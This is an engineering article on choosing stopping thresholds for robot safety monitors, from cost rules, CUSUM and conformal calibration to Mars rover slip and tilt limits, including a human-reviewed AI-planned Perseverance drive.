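The cost of intervening includes whatever the mission loses as a result. If stopping the robot would forfeit an observation worth $30,000, the threshold rises to 0.25, and under the cost rule the robot continues even at a one-in-five risk of being destroyed. If a life is at stake, forfeiting the same observation raises the threshold from about 1 in 27,000 to about 1 in 270.

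This result is the main argument for a hard limit, a maximum risk above which the monitor intervenes whatever the mission would lose. The operators gain from the observation, but a bystander bears the risk without benefiting or consenting. The people who estimate the observation's value may also be the ones who want it most, and an inflated estimate allows more risk. A fixed limit removes the incentive to inflate the estimate. It is also simple to test, and a planner that has run out of safe paths can't relax it.

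A hard limit still involves weighing risk against the value of the mission, because any workable limit accepts some danger for the mission's sake. Meeting a very strict limit can also use up money that would save more lives elsewhere. Worse, a very strict limit can force an intervention that is more dangerous than continuing. If continuing carries a risk of 0.0005 and the escape manoeuvre a risk of 0.001, a limit of 0.0004 would make the monitor choose the manoeuvre and double the risk.

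Engineers can fix that last problem by also requiring that the intervention reduce the total risk. The objection about pricing is convincing when only equipment is at stake, and the cost rule alone is then the better guide. When people could die, a hard limit is justified because it protects them from errors in *C*. The operators should still state openly how much risk the limit allows, and use the cost rule for decisions below it.

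### Filtering noisy readings

The simplest practical rule is a single-sample limit, which triggers on the first reading past a fixed value. Opportunity's slip check worked this way. The Limit Checker in NASA's Core Flight System, a set of reusable flight software, compares measurements with preset limits, reports violations and can start a prepared script of commands.

A monitor that acts on a single reading past the limit responds as fast as the sensor allows, but it also responds to noise. Suppose each reading on safe ground has a 0.1 percent chance of crossing the limit because of noise. At two readings per second, or 7,200 per hour, that produces about seven false alarms per hour. If the monitor instead needs two consecutive readings past the limit, and the errors are independent, the rate falls to less than one per 100 hours. Waiting for the second reading adds half a second, in which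 a robot moving at 2 metres per second travels another metre. Real errors often last longer than one reading, for example when mud covers a lens, so the actual improvement is usually smaller.

Engineers call this requirement persistence. Schneider Electric's *Specify when a Change in Value Triggers a Change in Point State*, a manual for industrial controllers, defines it as the time a value must stay past the limit before the system records an alarm. A looser version tolerates gaps. *Evaluation of Non-Cooperative DWC with Open-Loop and Closed Loop Simulations* (Wu, Lee and Cone, 2019) used a two-out-of-four rule for alerts in simulations of drones avoiding other aircraft.

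Requiring a reading to stay past its limit before acting does not help against a broken sensor. The launch-abort trigger that Melcher and colleagues use as an example averages four pressure sensors and recommends an abort if the average stays past its limit for a set period. Suppose the true pressure is 100 units, the trigger's limit is 80, and one sensor fails and reads zero. The average drops to 75 and stays there, so the trigger would recommend aborting a healthy flight. A separate check that discards suspect readings before averaging can prevent this. Using a middle value instead of the average would also work here, since the other three sensors still read 100.

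When a reading hovers around the limit, the alarm switches on and off repeatedly. The remedy is hysteresis, in which the alarm fires at one level and releases at a safer one. For example, slip readings of 38, 41, 39, 42, 37 and 29 percent would set off a 40 percent limit twice. If the alarm fires at 40 but releases only below 30, it fires once, at 41, and clears at 29. Some alarms should not release automatically. A stopped rover has no slip to measure, so a low reading after the stop is no evidence that the sand is safe.

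### Graded warning levels

A monitor can also respond in stages, with mild actions at low risk and drastic ones at high risk. Suppose the $150,000 robot can slow down at a cost of $20, which prevents 40 percent of losses, or stop at a cost of $300, which prevents 80 percent. Under the cost rule, slowing is worthwhile once *p* passes 20 / (0.4 × 150,000), or about 0.0003. Stopping costs $280 more and prevents a further 40 percent of losses, so it is the better choice only once *p* passes 280 / 60,000, or about 0.0047. That is nearly twice the threshold for a robot that can only stop, because slowing already removes part of the risk.

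PX4 applies this idea to a drone's battery. In its recommended setting, the drone warns the user at the first level, returns at a lower one and lands at the lowest. *Online Monitoring and Risk Assessment of Non-Cooperative UAVs* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) grades the threat from unauthorised drones near no-fly zones. The method predicts a drone's position, allows for uncertainty and calculates the drone's margin from the zone. The risk score is 1 minus the ratio of that margin to a chosen safe margin. If the safe margin were 100 metres, the paper's cutoffs of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 would correspond to margins of 50, 30 and 10 metres. The responses range from closer surveillance to automatic countermeasures. Users choose the cutoffs, and a score of 0.7 does not mean a 70 percent chance of a violation.

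A monitor can also separate its alert levels by time. According to NASA, its DAIDALUS software, which helps drones stay clear of other aircraft, has three standard alert levels: preventive, corrective and warning. Wu and colleagues set the corrective alert at 60 seconds before the aircraft would come too close, and the warning at 30 seconds. The corrective alert is meant to give the remote pilot time to contact air traffic control before manoeuvring.

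In their briefing's simulations of a million encounters, however, 75 to 85 percent of those with a corrective alert still escalated to a warning. The warning often followed within 5 seconds because the other aircraft had manoeuvred late. An early alert level gives people extra time only if the hazard develops slowly enough to trigger it well before the warning.

### Adding up weak evidence with CUSUM

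Some hazards raise the score only slightly but keep it raised, as when a slope gradually steepens. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, detects this by adding up the excess over time. E. S. Page published the method in 1954. If *z* is the latest score, *k* a constant called the drift and *S* the running sum, the update is

new *S* = max(0, old *S* + *z* − *k*)

The alarm fires when *S* reaches a limit *h*, and *S* then returns to zero. With a drift of 3 and a limit of 8, the scores 1, 5, 2, 6 and 7 give:

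| Sample | Score | Score minus drift | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 7 | 4 | 8, alarm |

A lone spike of 9 raises the sum only to 6. If the next scores are all 1, the sum falls to 4, 2 and 0 without an alarm. A limit on single scores, set high enough to avoid an alarm on that spike, would have missed the sequence in the table. A persistence rule that required three scores in a row above 3 would also have missed it, because the 2 in the middle would have restarted the count.

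The drift *k* determines which steady scores can cause an alarm, and the limit *h* affects how long they take to do so. A score *z* that stays above the drift causes an alarm after about *h* / (*z* − *k*) samples, while one that stays at or below it never does. With these settings, a steady 5 takes four samples and a steady 4 takes eight, which at two samples per second reduces the lead time by 2 and 4 seconds. A single score of 11 still triggers the alarm at once, because it raises the sum from 0 to the limit of 8.

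Kang and Seo first convert each score into its distance from the site's normal median, measured in units of normal spread. Their drift of 3 is therefore three times the normal spread, and about 97 percent of readings in normal driving fall below it. In theory, CUSUM is guaranteed to detect changes quickly only if there is a known statistical model of how the scores change, which a learned hazard score does not provide. Kang and Seo set the limit from driving data instead, and in their field tests CUSUM caught more hazards than the other alarm rules they tried.

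### Setting the threshold from a false-alarm budget

When engineers can't calculate the threshold from costs, they can start from the highest false-alarm rate that the operators accept. They run the monitor on safe driving and choose the lowest threshold that keeps false alarms within that rate. This requires no examples of failure, which is an advantage because collecting each one could destroy a vehicle.

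Kang and Seo allowed 10 false alarms per hour and set the limit *h* at each site from only the first 2 minutes of normal driving. One alarm in 2 minutes amounts to 30 per hour, so the limit had to be high enough to produce none. Over all the normal driving at the five sites, the false alarm rates were 7.9, 9.8, 12.9, 12.2 and 7.3 per hour. Two sites exceeded the 10 allowed, although the rate of 12.9 comes from only two false alarms in 9.3 minutes. A longer trial drive would give a steadier limit, provided it covered the same kinds of ground as the mission.

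The cost rule can test whether a false-alarm budget is sensible. If each false alarm costs $300, a budget of ten per hour costs $3,000 an hour. If the robot is worth $150,000 and intervening prevents 80 percent of losses, the monitor must catch about one hazard every 40 hours that would otherwise destroy the robot to cover that cost. A robot on easy ground may meet such hazards far less often and need a smaller budget. The calculation also overstates the monitor's value if people start to ignore an alarm that is usually false.

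A budget limits only false alarms. A monitor with a useless score can meet it and still miss every hazard, so meeting the budget is weak evidence that a monitor works unless its detection rate is also measured.

### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration applies the method already described for map errors to alarm scores, and so turns a budget into a statistical guarantee. Suppose engineers record 99 safe drives and note the highest score in each one. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes this use of one maximum per run as simple but conservative. For a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the threshold is the score at position

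(99 + 1) × (1 − 0.05) = 95

when the scores are sorted from smallest to largest. If the result is not a whole number, it is rounded up. The reasoning is simple. If the next safe drive resembles the other 99, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the 95th smallest calibration score only if it lands in one of the top five places, and the chance of that is 5 percent.

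The extra 1 in the formula accounts for the new drive. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) omits this correction and therefore describes its error level as approximate. Under the formula, a 5 percent rate requires at least 19 safe drives, and a 0.1 percent rate requires at least 999.

Each score is the maximum for a drive, so the guarantee applies to whole drives rather than single readings. No more than 5 percent of safe drives should contain a false alarm.

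The 5 percent is also an average over all the sets of calibration drives the engineers might have collected. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) makes this point about the standard guarantee. Any one set of 99 drives may be unusually calm or rough, so the true rate varies from set to set, with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points if the drives are independent.

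To limit missed alarms, engineers must calibrate the monitor on unsafe runs, because safe drives can't show how often it misses. In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) did this for an alarm meant for test pilots. They simulated an aircraft with uncertain handling until they had 50 runs in which its sideways acceleration reached 0.5 g. They then set the alarm so that it would give less than 0.25 seconds of warning in at most a chosen share of such runs. Over 10 sets of calibration data, each tested on 500 trajectories, the average miss rate stayed within the chosen limit.

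That guarantee doesn't limit false alarms, which Feldman and colleagues measured separately. A quarter of a second also gives a pilot very little time to react. Unsafe runs are easy to collect only in simulation. If no threshold can meet the limits on both misses and false alarms, calibration can't fix the conflict, and the engineers must either find a better score or relax one of the limits.

### Why changing terrain breaks the guarantee

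The ranking argument requires the new drive to be exchangeable with the calibration drives, meaning that every order of the 100 drives is equally likely. Suppose the 99 calibration drives were on firm grass and the robot then moves to loose gravel, where even safe driving produces higher scores. The new drive is then more likely to rank near the top. If 30 percent of safe drives on gravel exceed the threshold, the false-alarm rate is 30 percent, and the calibration drives do not reveal it. If gravel lowers the scores instead, false alarms become rarer but the monitor may miss more hazards.

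Besides terrain, operator behaviour, worn hardware and drifting sensors can also invalidate the monitor's calibration, according to *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026). The paper also notes that successive readings from a robot are correlated and so not exchangeable. A software update that changes the vehicle's control policy may change the scores too, according to *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). A team that retrains its planner should therefore recalibrate the monitor, even if the monitor is unchanged.

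A change in conditions after calibration matters only if it alters the scores. In a test on predicting road users' movements, *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) reports that moving from Boston to Singapore barely changed the errors, with 90th percentiles of 23.9 and 23.7 metres, but switching from straight driving to turns changed them enough to require a corrected method. In *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026), margins calibrated on slow traffic covered 89.7 percent of slow vehicles but 99.8 percent of fast ones, which followed straighter paths. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) found that successful robot-arm runs had similar scores on familiar and new tasks, which suggests that its thresholds would transfer. None of these tests involved rough ground, where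 a change of soil can alter both the camera image and the vehicle's motion.

One remedy is to widen the margin in advance. *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses robust conformal prediction, whose guarantee holds as long as the new distribution of scores stays within a set distance of the old one. Engineers must choose that distance before they know the new terrain. The other remedy is to recalibrate on arrival, as Kang and Seo did. This works only if the trial drive is safe and typical of what follows. Two minutes on a level track, for example, would be a poor basis for setting the threshold on slopes.

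### Matching the rule to the hazard

| Hazard | Suitable rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Person or drop-off close to the stopping distance | Single-sample limit, with a hard limit on risk to people | There is no time for a second reading |
| Rollover, from measured tilt | Short persistence, plus a higher single-sample limit near the tipping angle | Bumps cause brief peaks, but a real tip develops fast |
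| Sinkage, with slip checks every few metres | Single-sample limit and no automatic release | The wheels could dig in before the next check, and slip disappears once the vehicle stops |
| Sinkage, with continuous slip readings | CUSUM | Slip can build up gradually |
| Worsening slope seen by a camera | CUSUM with a limit set from a false-alarm budget | Each image gives weak evidence, and the score is not a probability |
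| High motor current | Persistence and a lower release level | Small rocks cause short surges, and the current may hover near the limit |
| Low battery | Graded levels | The charge falls slowly, so mild actions have time to work |
| Lost radio link | Persistence | Short dropouts are common and often harmless |
| Approaching terrain or another aircraft | Graded levels based on time remaining | An early alert allows a gentle manoeuvre, and a late one needs an immediate response |

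## How Mars rover teams set and change their stopping limits

Because of the radio delay, the people who choose a threshold for a Mars rover cannot adjust it once the drive has begun. Drivers at JPL therefore set the limits beforehand, the rover stops itself if it crosses one, and the drivers decide what to do after they have seen its data. (JPL calls the drivers "rover planners", but they are people rather than route-planning software.)

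JPL calls the onboard monitor fault protection. Rankin, Maimone and colleagues describe its record over 738 attempted drives from 2012 to 2019 in *Mars Curiosity Rover Mobility Trends During the First Seven Years*. The rover reached its goal on 622. The other 116 drives ended early or never started, 53 of them for reasons unrelated to mobility, such as an unstowed robotic arm. Mobility protection stopped or prevented the remaining 63. It did so in 16 different ways, which the table groups under broader headings.

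| What stopped or prevented the drive | Drives |
|---|---|
| Suspension angle outside its limits | 13 |
| Wheel slip above its limit | 11 |
| Stalled or overloaded motor | 8 |
| No safe path, or an obstacle too close | 8 |
| Too many visual odometry failures | 5 |
| Tilt or pitch above its limit | 5 |
| Heading outside its limits | 4 |
| Command ran past its time limit | 4 |
| Edge of a permitted zone | 2 |
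| An earlier drive in the same plan had failed | 2 |
| Much wheel travel with little net progress | 1 |

In 26 of the 116 cases, the rover ran out of time, as the drivers had predicted, so these were not alarms. *Robotic Operations During Perseverance’s First Extended Mission* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats a time cutoff as the normal end of an autonomous drive by Perseverance, Curiosity’s successor.

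Despite the stops, Curiosity covered 91.7 percent of the distance planned for the attempted drives. Rankin and colleagues consider the 8.3 percent shortfall acceptable in exchange for protecting the rover. The team cleared 81 percent of the faults within a sol or two, so a typical stop did little harm compared with losing the vehicle.

Nobody knows how many of the 63 stops prevented damage, just as nobody knows whether Opportunity's stop on sol 603 did. At least two look like false alarms. On sol 1689, the team had set the heading limits incorrectly. On sol 683, the rover turned to avoid an obstacle and crossed a heading limit that its navigation software did not take into account.

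### Choosing limits before a drive

While Curiosity moves, its software compares the rover's state with the limits eight times per second. At its top speed of 4.2 centimetres per second, the rover travels about half a centimetre between checks. The eight-per-second rate applies to quantities the rover can sense continuously, such as tilt and suspension angle. The rover measures slip by visual odometry, usually only once per metre.

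Curiosity can tilt 45 degrees in any direction without tipping over, and its default tilt limit is 30 degrees. Drivers usually set a much lower limit for each drive. They build a three-dimensional map from the rover's images, place a simulated rover at successive points along the route and let it settle onto the ground. The simulation predicts the range of tilt and suspension angles, and the drivers set the limits slightly outside that range.

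On sol 472, for example, the simulation predicted a maximum tilt of 8 degrees and the drivers set the limit at 12. The rover stopped at a tilt of 12.3 degrees, after four readings in a row exceeded the limit. It was far from tipping over, but the extra tilt meant that it had drifted off course or that the map did not match the ground. Setting the limit a few degrees above the predicted tilt can reveal errors in the plan's assumptions before the vehicle is in danger.

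The suspension limits work similarly. Curiosity's middle and rear wheels on each side share a pivoting arm called a bogie, whose default limit is 17 degrees. On sol 1751 a middle wheel climbed a tall rock, the bogie reached 17.5 degrees and the rover stopped. If the simulation predicts an angle above the default, the drivers raise the limit to just above the prediction. The rover can then cross the bump they have already seen, but an unexpected larger one will still stop the drive.

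Curiosity normally stops if one slip measurement exceeds 60 percent or two consecutive measurements exceed 40 percent. The first limit stops the rover quickly when slip is severe, and the second stops it when moderate slip persists. For example, hypothetical readings of 35, 45, 38 and 55 percent would not stop the rover, because none exceeds 60 and no two in a row exceed 40. Readings of 35, 45 and 48 percent would stop it at the third.

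Curiosity's measure of wheel slip also counts sideways sliding, because it compares where each wheel ended up with where it would have been on perfect ground. The software calculates it only once the rover has driven at least 35 centimetres, since a small position error over a shorter distance could look like severe slip. Drivers adjust the limits to suit the soil, the slope and the rover's recent performance. They also have to consider nearby obstacles, because a higher slip limit lets the rover stray farther from its planned path before it stops.

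### What happens after a stop

A stopped drive can produce two kinds of error. A goal error means the rover is still safe but could not complete a command, for instance because the next step would have crossed the edge of a permitted zone. A motion error means the rover exceeded a safety threshold, so the team must assess the situation and correct it. A motion error also sets a goal error, since the rover has stopped short of its destination.

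Either error blocks all further driving until it is cleared. When a drive only runs out of time, the software clears the error automatically so that the rover can turn to a good angle for sending data. After most other stops, people have to clear it in the next set of commands.

The team needs to see the ground before deciding how to respond to a fault. After certain faults, Perseverance automatically sends its last few pairs of images at high priority (Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues, 2023, *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign*). Drivers can then clear the error and continue, change the limit, or choose another route.

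### How Opportunity's entrapment led to a 20-metre check

Visual odometry was slow on Curiosity. Each measurement took 47 seconds on average, while driving a metre at top speed took about 24 seconds. Measuring slip this way after every metre of a 100-metre drive would therefore add about 78 minutes to 40 minutes of driving. Checking once every 20 metres would add less than 10 minutes.

The team chose the 20-metre interval by asking how deeply it was willing to bury the wheels if the rover unexpectedly stopped moving forward. Opportunity had no such limit in 2005, when it dug in after some 45 metres of commanded motion. Townsend and Maimone (2024) put its slip at 99.9 percent, with the wheels 80 percent buried. Opportunity escaped after five weeks, but Spirit became stuck in May 2009 and eight months of recovery work failed to free it.

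In Curiosity's slip-check mode, the rover drives 20 metres without measuring slip, then takes stereo images before and after a 40-centimetre step. If slip on that step exceeds the limit, the drive ends. This limits any digging to roughly 20 metres of wheel travel.

The team rarely used that mode on its own. A more common mode switches from occasional checks to continuous visual odometry when tilt, slip, turning rate or average motor current suggests trouble. Motor current takes almost no resources to monitor and rises when soft ground makes the wheels harder to turn. JPL first added a current check to Opportunity's software after the 2005 entrapment and later improved it for Curiosity.

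On sol 672, Curiosity was driving backwards when its average motor current rose above the limit. This triggered a slip measurement, and the rover stopped because of the result. The wheels had begun to sink, but the team recovered the rover in one sol. Measuring slip only when motor current exceeded the limit gave most of the protection of constant checking in a fraction of the time.

### Two attempts to drive through high slip

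Slip matters partly because it makes the wheels travel farther for the same progress. On a straight path with constant slip, the wheels must travel 1 / (1 − slip) metres for the rover to advance one metre.

| Slip | Wheel travel per metre of progress | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | 1.7 metres | Curiosity's usual limit for two measurements in a row |
| 60 percent | 2.5 metres | Curiosity's usual limit for one measurement |
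| 90 percent | 10 metres | Raised limit on sol 2087 |
| 98.7 percent | 77 metres | Slip measured on sol 2087 |

Raising the slip limit from 60 to 90 percent allows four times as much wheel travel per metre of progress, and much of that extra travel can dig the wheels into the ground.

On sol 2086, Curiosity stopped at 64.8 percent slip while climbing at a tilt of about 18 degrees. A steep, flat rock was under its right rear wheel and a ridge was in front of its right front wheel. The team raised the single-measurement limit to 90 percent and had the rover drive forward again on the next sol. Slip reached 98.7 percent, and the rover made no forward progress while its right middle wheel dragged a rock backwards. On sol 2089 the team backed it up 1 metre and sent it forward by a different route, which worked.

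The slip protection remained on and could stop the rover before it had dug for long, so trying again was not reckless. But the higher limit could help only if the rover had been about to get past the obstruction. The rock, the ridge and the slope were still there on sol 2087, and the team dealt with them by changing the route.

Curiosity had faced a harder case almost four years earlier, in the rippled sand of Hidden Valley. On sol 709, its slip grew from 45 to 77.5 percent over seven steps. The usual limit of 40 percent on two consecutive measurements would have stopped the rover at the second step. But the drivers had set a limit of 90 percent on any single measurement for that part of the drive, and slip never reached it.

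The rover stopped instead because of a check meant to catch it driving back and forth between obstacles. The check detects a lot of commanded motion with little net progress, such as 4.5 metres commanded and only 2 achieved. The team had left it on during the drive. Near the end, the rover had moved only 0.54 metres when commanded to move 2.

The team tried the sand again on sol 710, with a limit of 70 percent slip on five consecutive steps. Curiosity reached that limit after more than 17.35 metres of commanded travel and 7.78 metres of actual progress. On sol 711 a turn on the spot ran past its time limit, and the team used the camera on the robotic arm to photograph the wheels, which had sunk about 9 centimetres.

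Curiosity cannot measure sinkage directly, so slip is one of its few onboard warnings that the wheels are digging in. Raising the slip limit in sand weakens that warning where the team needs it most. After Hidden Valley, the team favoured measuring slip on every step, even though this slowed the rover's drives.

### Perseverance on a slippery slope

Perseverance has a second computer and an image-processing chip that let it run visual odometry while driving at nearly full speed. By December 2025 it had used visual odometry for more than 99 percent of its driving, according to Maimone, Verma and colleagues in *Roving on the Edge*. Checking slip less often no longer saved much time, but the team still had to choose the limit at which the rover would stop.

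In September and October 2024, Perseverance climbed Summerland Trail, a slope on the way to the rim of Jezero Crater. The slope began at 15 to 20 degrees and looked like ground that earlier drives had crossed easily, but the surface was loose dust and sand under a thin crust. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Looks Back While Climbing Slippery Slope* reports that on several days the rover covered only about half the distance it would have on firmer ground, and once just 20 percent of the planned route.

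The team raised the slip limits, but many drives still ended early. From 3 October it tested other ways of climbing, including driving backwards, crossing the slope diagonally and staying closer to the northern edge, as NASA reported at the time. The drivers thought the rocks poking through the surface on that side might offer better grip. The change of route eventually got the rover to the top.

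The solution also included higher limits. Maimone and colleagues used new settings, called slip tables, that let the autonomous navigation software keep working with slip limits above 50 percent. The drivers also widened the heading limits, because the rover slid sideways and turned as it crossed the slope. Without these changes, the slip the team now expected would have kept ending drives before the rover reached firmer ground.

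At Midtoya, a sandy area with small, loose rocks, the rover slipped by more than 94 percent on slopes of around 20 degrees. At 94 percent slip, it needs nearly 17 metres of wheel travel to advance 1 metre. The scientists wanted to reach bedrock there but gave up and moved on.

### When the slip measurement itself fails

A slip limit offers no protection if the rover cannot measure slip. In late November 2024, Perseverance reached a 75-metre stretch of ground so smooth and uniform that visual odometry kept failing to find features to track. Three drives across it produced 34 failures, or 42 percent of the mission's visual odometry failures up to December 2025.

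Rovers normally stop after a set number of such failures, because each one leaves a stretch of driving with unknown slip, and the errors in estimated position accumulate. A high count means that the monitor has lost one of its ways to detect dangerous ground, not that the ground is dangerous.

Before Thanksgiving, the Perseverance team considered raising the permitted number of failures to 20. The Spokesman-Review reports that one engineer called this a reasonable balance of risk, while another warned that the rover might be on a steeper hill with more slip. They agreed on 20, and the rover stopped after about 50 metres. This matches the sol 1342 drive, which ended after 21 failures over 50 metres.

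For the next drive, on sol 1347, the drivers switched off the failure limit and instead programmed a slip check that required one successful visual odometry measurement every 20 metres. According to the mechanical design specifications, the rover could still free itself after 20 metres of wheel motion without progress. The ground had also been firm on the earlier drives and was unlikely to trap the wheels.

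Visual odometry failures continued for the first 26 metres, after which the ground had enough texture for it to work normally again. At least one measurement must have succeeded within the first 20 metres, or the replacement check should have stopped the drive. The team had disabled a protection, but the replacement still limited how far the rover could drive without a successful measurement.

The new check suited the hazard better in one way, because it limited the rover to 20 metres of travel without a slip measurement, a distance based on what the vehicle can survive. The old limit of 20 failures did not set a distance, since the failures could be spread out or all in a row. The new check's weakness is that it depends on the rover being able to dig itself out after 20 metres, which is more likely on firm ground than in deep sand.

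### When raising a limit is sound

Engineers have the strongest case for raising a limit when they can show that it was stricter than the hazard required. They originally limited Perseverance's autonomous navigation software, AutoNav, to climbing slopes of no more than 16 degrees, based on the worst performance of Curiosity's test rover in pure sand dunes. That limit allowed nearly all the driving on the crater floor for three years, but steeper and rockier ground then kept AutoNav out of use for about two months in 2024.

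The team ran Monte Carlo studies, which simulate many drives with randomly varied conditions, and concluded that a higher tilt limit would not harm overall performance. By October 2024 Perseverance was using AutoNav on tilts above 20 degrees. Tilt alone could not predict how badly the rover would slip at Summerland Trail, so the higher limit was reasonable only because separate slip protection could still end a drive.

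Engineers made a similar adjustment to the robotic arm's force limits, with an even clearer basis because they knew what load the hardware could bear. In 2021 the arm stopped while moving out of its storage position because a sideways force exceeded its limit by 1 newton. Engineers raised the limit, but the fault returned twice in 2024, probably because of steep tilt and cold. They then worked out limits specific to the storage position that kept every part of the arm within its structural strength.

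There is no comparable figure for soft sand. At Hidden Valley the team did not know how much slip the rover could sustain before it became stuck, and rising slip was the main evidence that it was close to that point. The slip limit had to be somewhat higher than usual for the rover to cross sand at all. But slip that rises step after step is a worse sign than steady slip at the same level, and a single limit of 90 percent does not take the trend into account. If the team had kept a lower limit for consecutive measurements, the rover could have continued after one bad step but would have stopped before taking seven in a row.

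The reason for changing a limit also matters. A stop just before a holiday can lose several sols because no drivers are on duty to restart the rover. Under the cost rule, a longer delay justifies a higher threshold, but the holiday is not evidence that the ground is safer. On sol 1347, the team had such evidence because the ground was firm, and it also had a fixed bound on the harm if that evidence proved wrong. Both are necessary because a team that has just seen several harmless stops will easily believe that the next one will be harmless too.

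None of these changes led to the loss of a rover, but that is weak support for the limits chosen, because there were only a few cases and in most of them another check or a second stop ended the drive. On sol 709, a check that the engineers had not designed for slip ended the drive.

Changing a limit can also unintentionally affect other parts of the monitor. Verma and colleagues describe how Perseverance's motors sometimes damaged their brakes when a wheel jammed against a rock. The brakes worked in pairs, so a jammed motor's brake could not close until the other motor in the pair had stopped. Meanwhile, the jammed motor could spring backwards, and its brake then closed on a moving shaft. Each motor could tolerate only five such events in the whole mission, and one steering motor had three within 156 sols.

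Engineers changed nine settings, mainly so that a limit on sustained motor current would stop a motor before the stall detector did, and more gently. After Summerland Trail, the steering motors began to exceed that limit on easy ground. Maimone and colleagues traced these false alarms to the earlier changes, which had stopped the software from tracking motor movement after it released the motors. The team fixed this by extending the tracking to 120 seconds.

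### AI-planned routes and longer drives

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove 210 and 246 metres along routes planned by Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic (JPL, *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, 2026). Claude analysed orbital images and slope maps, identified boulder fields, sand ripples and other features, and produced a path with waypoints.

JPL's description of the route as made "without the input of human route planners" applies only to the first version. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, engineers gave the model data and experience from years of driving, then reviewed its plans and made minor changes before sending them. At one narrow corridor, images from the ground showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly than the orbital images the model had seen, so the drivers divided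 the route there more precisely.

The team also ran the commands through a virtual replica of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. JPL says this was to ensure the commands were fully compatible with the flight software. Anthropic adds that the simulation predicted the rover's positions and any hazards along the route. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* explains that the rover still chose its own path between waypoints during the drive, and that the drivers later examined why it chose one option over another.

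The two drives show that a model can produce a usable route when people and simulation check it first. They don't establish a failure rate, and neither organisation compares the routes with ones human drivers would have drawn for the same ground. Neither explains in its announcement who set the stopping limits. Those limits matter whether a person or a model plans the route, because a simulation can miss loose soil that looks firm, as human drivers did at Summerland Trail.

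Drives are also becoming less dependent on contact with Earth. In February 2026, Perseverance first used a system that finds the rover's position by matching its own images to a map made from orbit. This corrects the position errors that build up over a long drive and could otherwise lead the rover into a keep-out zone. NASA says the rover can now receive commands to drive potentially unlimited distances without contacting Earth.

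The system runs on a fast commercial processor with some faulty memory, so the rover repeats the calculation and accepts a position only if two results agree. At first the results had to match exactly, but the engineers later allowed differences of up to about 10 centimetres so that a newly faulty bit of memory would not necessarily cause a rejection. This was one of the easier limits to justify relaxing, because 10 centimetres is small compared with the map's resolution of 50 centimetres. In the first full run on Mars, one attempt failed a memory check and the next two gave identical positions.

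On 11 October 2026 Perseverance broke Opportunity's record for the longest distance driven on another world (NASA, 2026). It had driven 45.22 kilometres, more than 90 percent of that with AutoNav, according to collectSPACE's *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world* (2026). Its longest drive in one sol was about 412 metres. On drives that long, the rover's drivers have no close-up images of much of the ground, so they cannot use a detailed simulation to tailor every tilt and suspension limit, as they did for Curiosity's shorter drives. They must either accept broader limits for the unseen part of the route or have the rover stop more often so that people can look at the ground ahead.

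## Learning an alarm from the moments when people took over

The Mars teams set limits on quantities that a rover can measure, such as slip and tilt. Off-road robots also meet hazards that no single measurement reveals in time, such as a bank that gradually steepens under one side, so some engineers train an alarm on examples instead. Field logs contain very few rollovers and entrapments to learn from because the supervisor takes over first. They do contain many approaches to danger, but no one knows how those would have ended without the takeover.

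A takeover doesn't prove that a failure was coming. Fortune (2016) reported that drivers of Google's self-driving cars took control 69 times for safety reasons in one reporting period. Google simulated these events and found that the driver had prevented contact with another object in only 13. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes the method, which uses the recording up to the takeover to simulate the next few seconds as if nobody had intervened. This method is harder to apply off-road. Kang and Seo point out that simulators still don't capture the full range of interaction between a robot and rough terrain, and a real rollover can end a field campaign.

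Some takeovers have little to do with danger. *FLINT* (Bonilla, Boisvert and colleagues, 2026) describes a field trial of a wheeled robot and separates takeovers in which the software had misjudged the terrain from those in which it had judged the terrain correctly but the planner could not handle a sharp turn or a trail junction. An alarm trained on both would partly learn to predict sharp turns. Kang and Seo therefore use only takeovers prompted by a hazard to the robot.

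### Earlier ways to learn from takeovers

*LaND* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020) trained a network to predict when a person would take over. A small wheeled robot drove 17.4 kilometres of sidewalk while a person followed with a remote control. The person took over when the robot hit an obstacle, entered the street or a driveway, or was about to do so. This happened 1,926 times, or about once every 9 metres. The network takes the current camera image and a series of planned steering commands, and outputs the probability of a takeover at each step. The robot follows the series with the lowest sum of probabilities.

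On 2.3 kilometres of new sidewalk, LaND averaged 87.5 metres between takeovers, compared with 13.4 metres for a method that imitated recorded driving. Takeovers therefore carry useful information about danger. But Kahn and colleagues used the predictions of takeovers only to choose a path, so the robot would take the least dangerous path even when every path was dangerous.

*Proactive Anomaly Detection for Robot Navigation with Multi-Sensor Fusion* (Ji, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2022) describes PAAD, an alarm for a robot that drives between rows of corn. PAAD predicts failures, defined as states from which the robot cannot continue its task without a person, rather than the takeovers themselves. Its network combines a camera image, lidar readings and a drawing of the planned path to estimate the probability of failure at ten points up to 1.8 metres ahead. The alarm fires when a weighted average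 of these probabilities exceeds 0.5 three times in a row.

In a test on recordings from 1.3 kilometres of field, PAAD caught 10 of 11 failures and raised 9 false alarms. A simple lidar rule, which fired when nearby objects blocked most of the view, caught 4 and raised more than 50. Drawing the planned path as an image also helped. In one comparison, three networks that received steering commands instead of the image made much the same prediction whichever way the robot planned to go.

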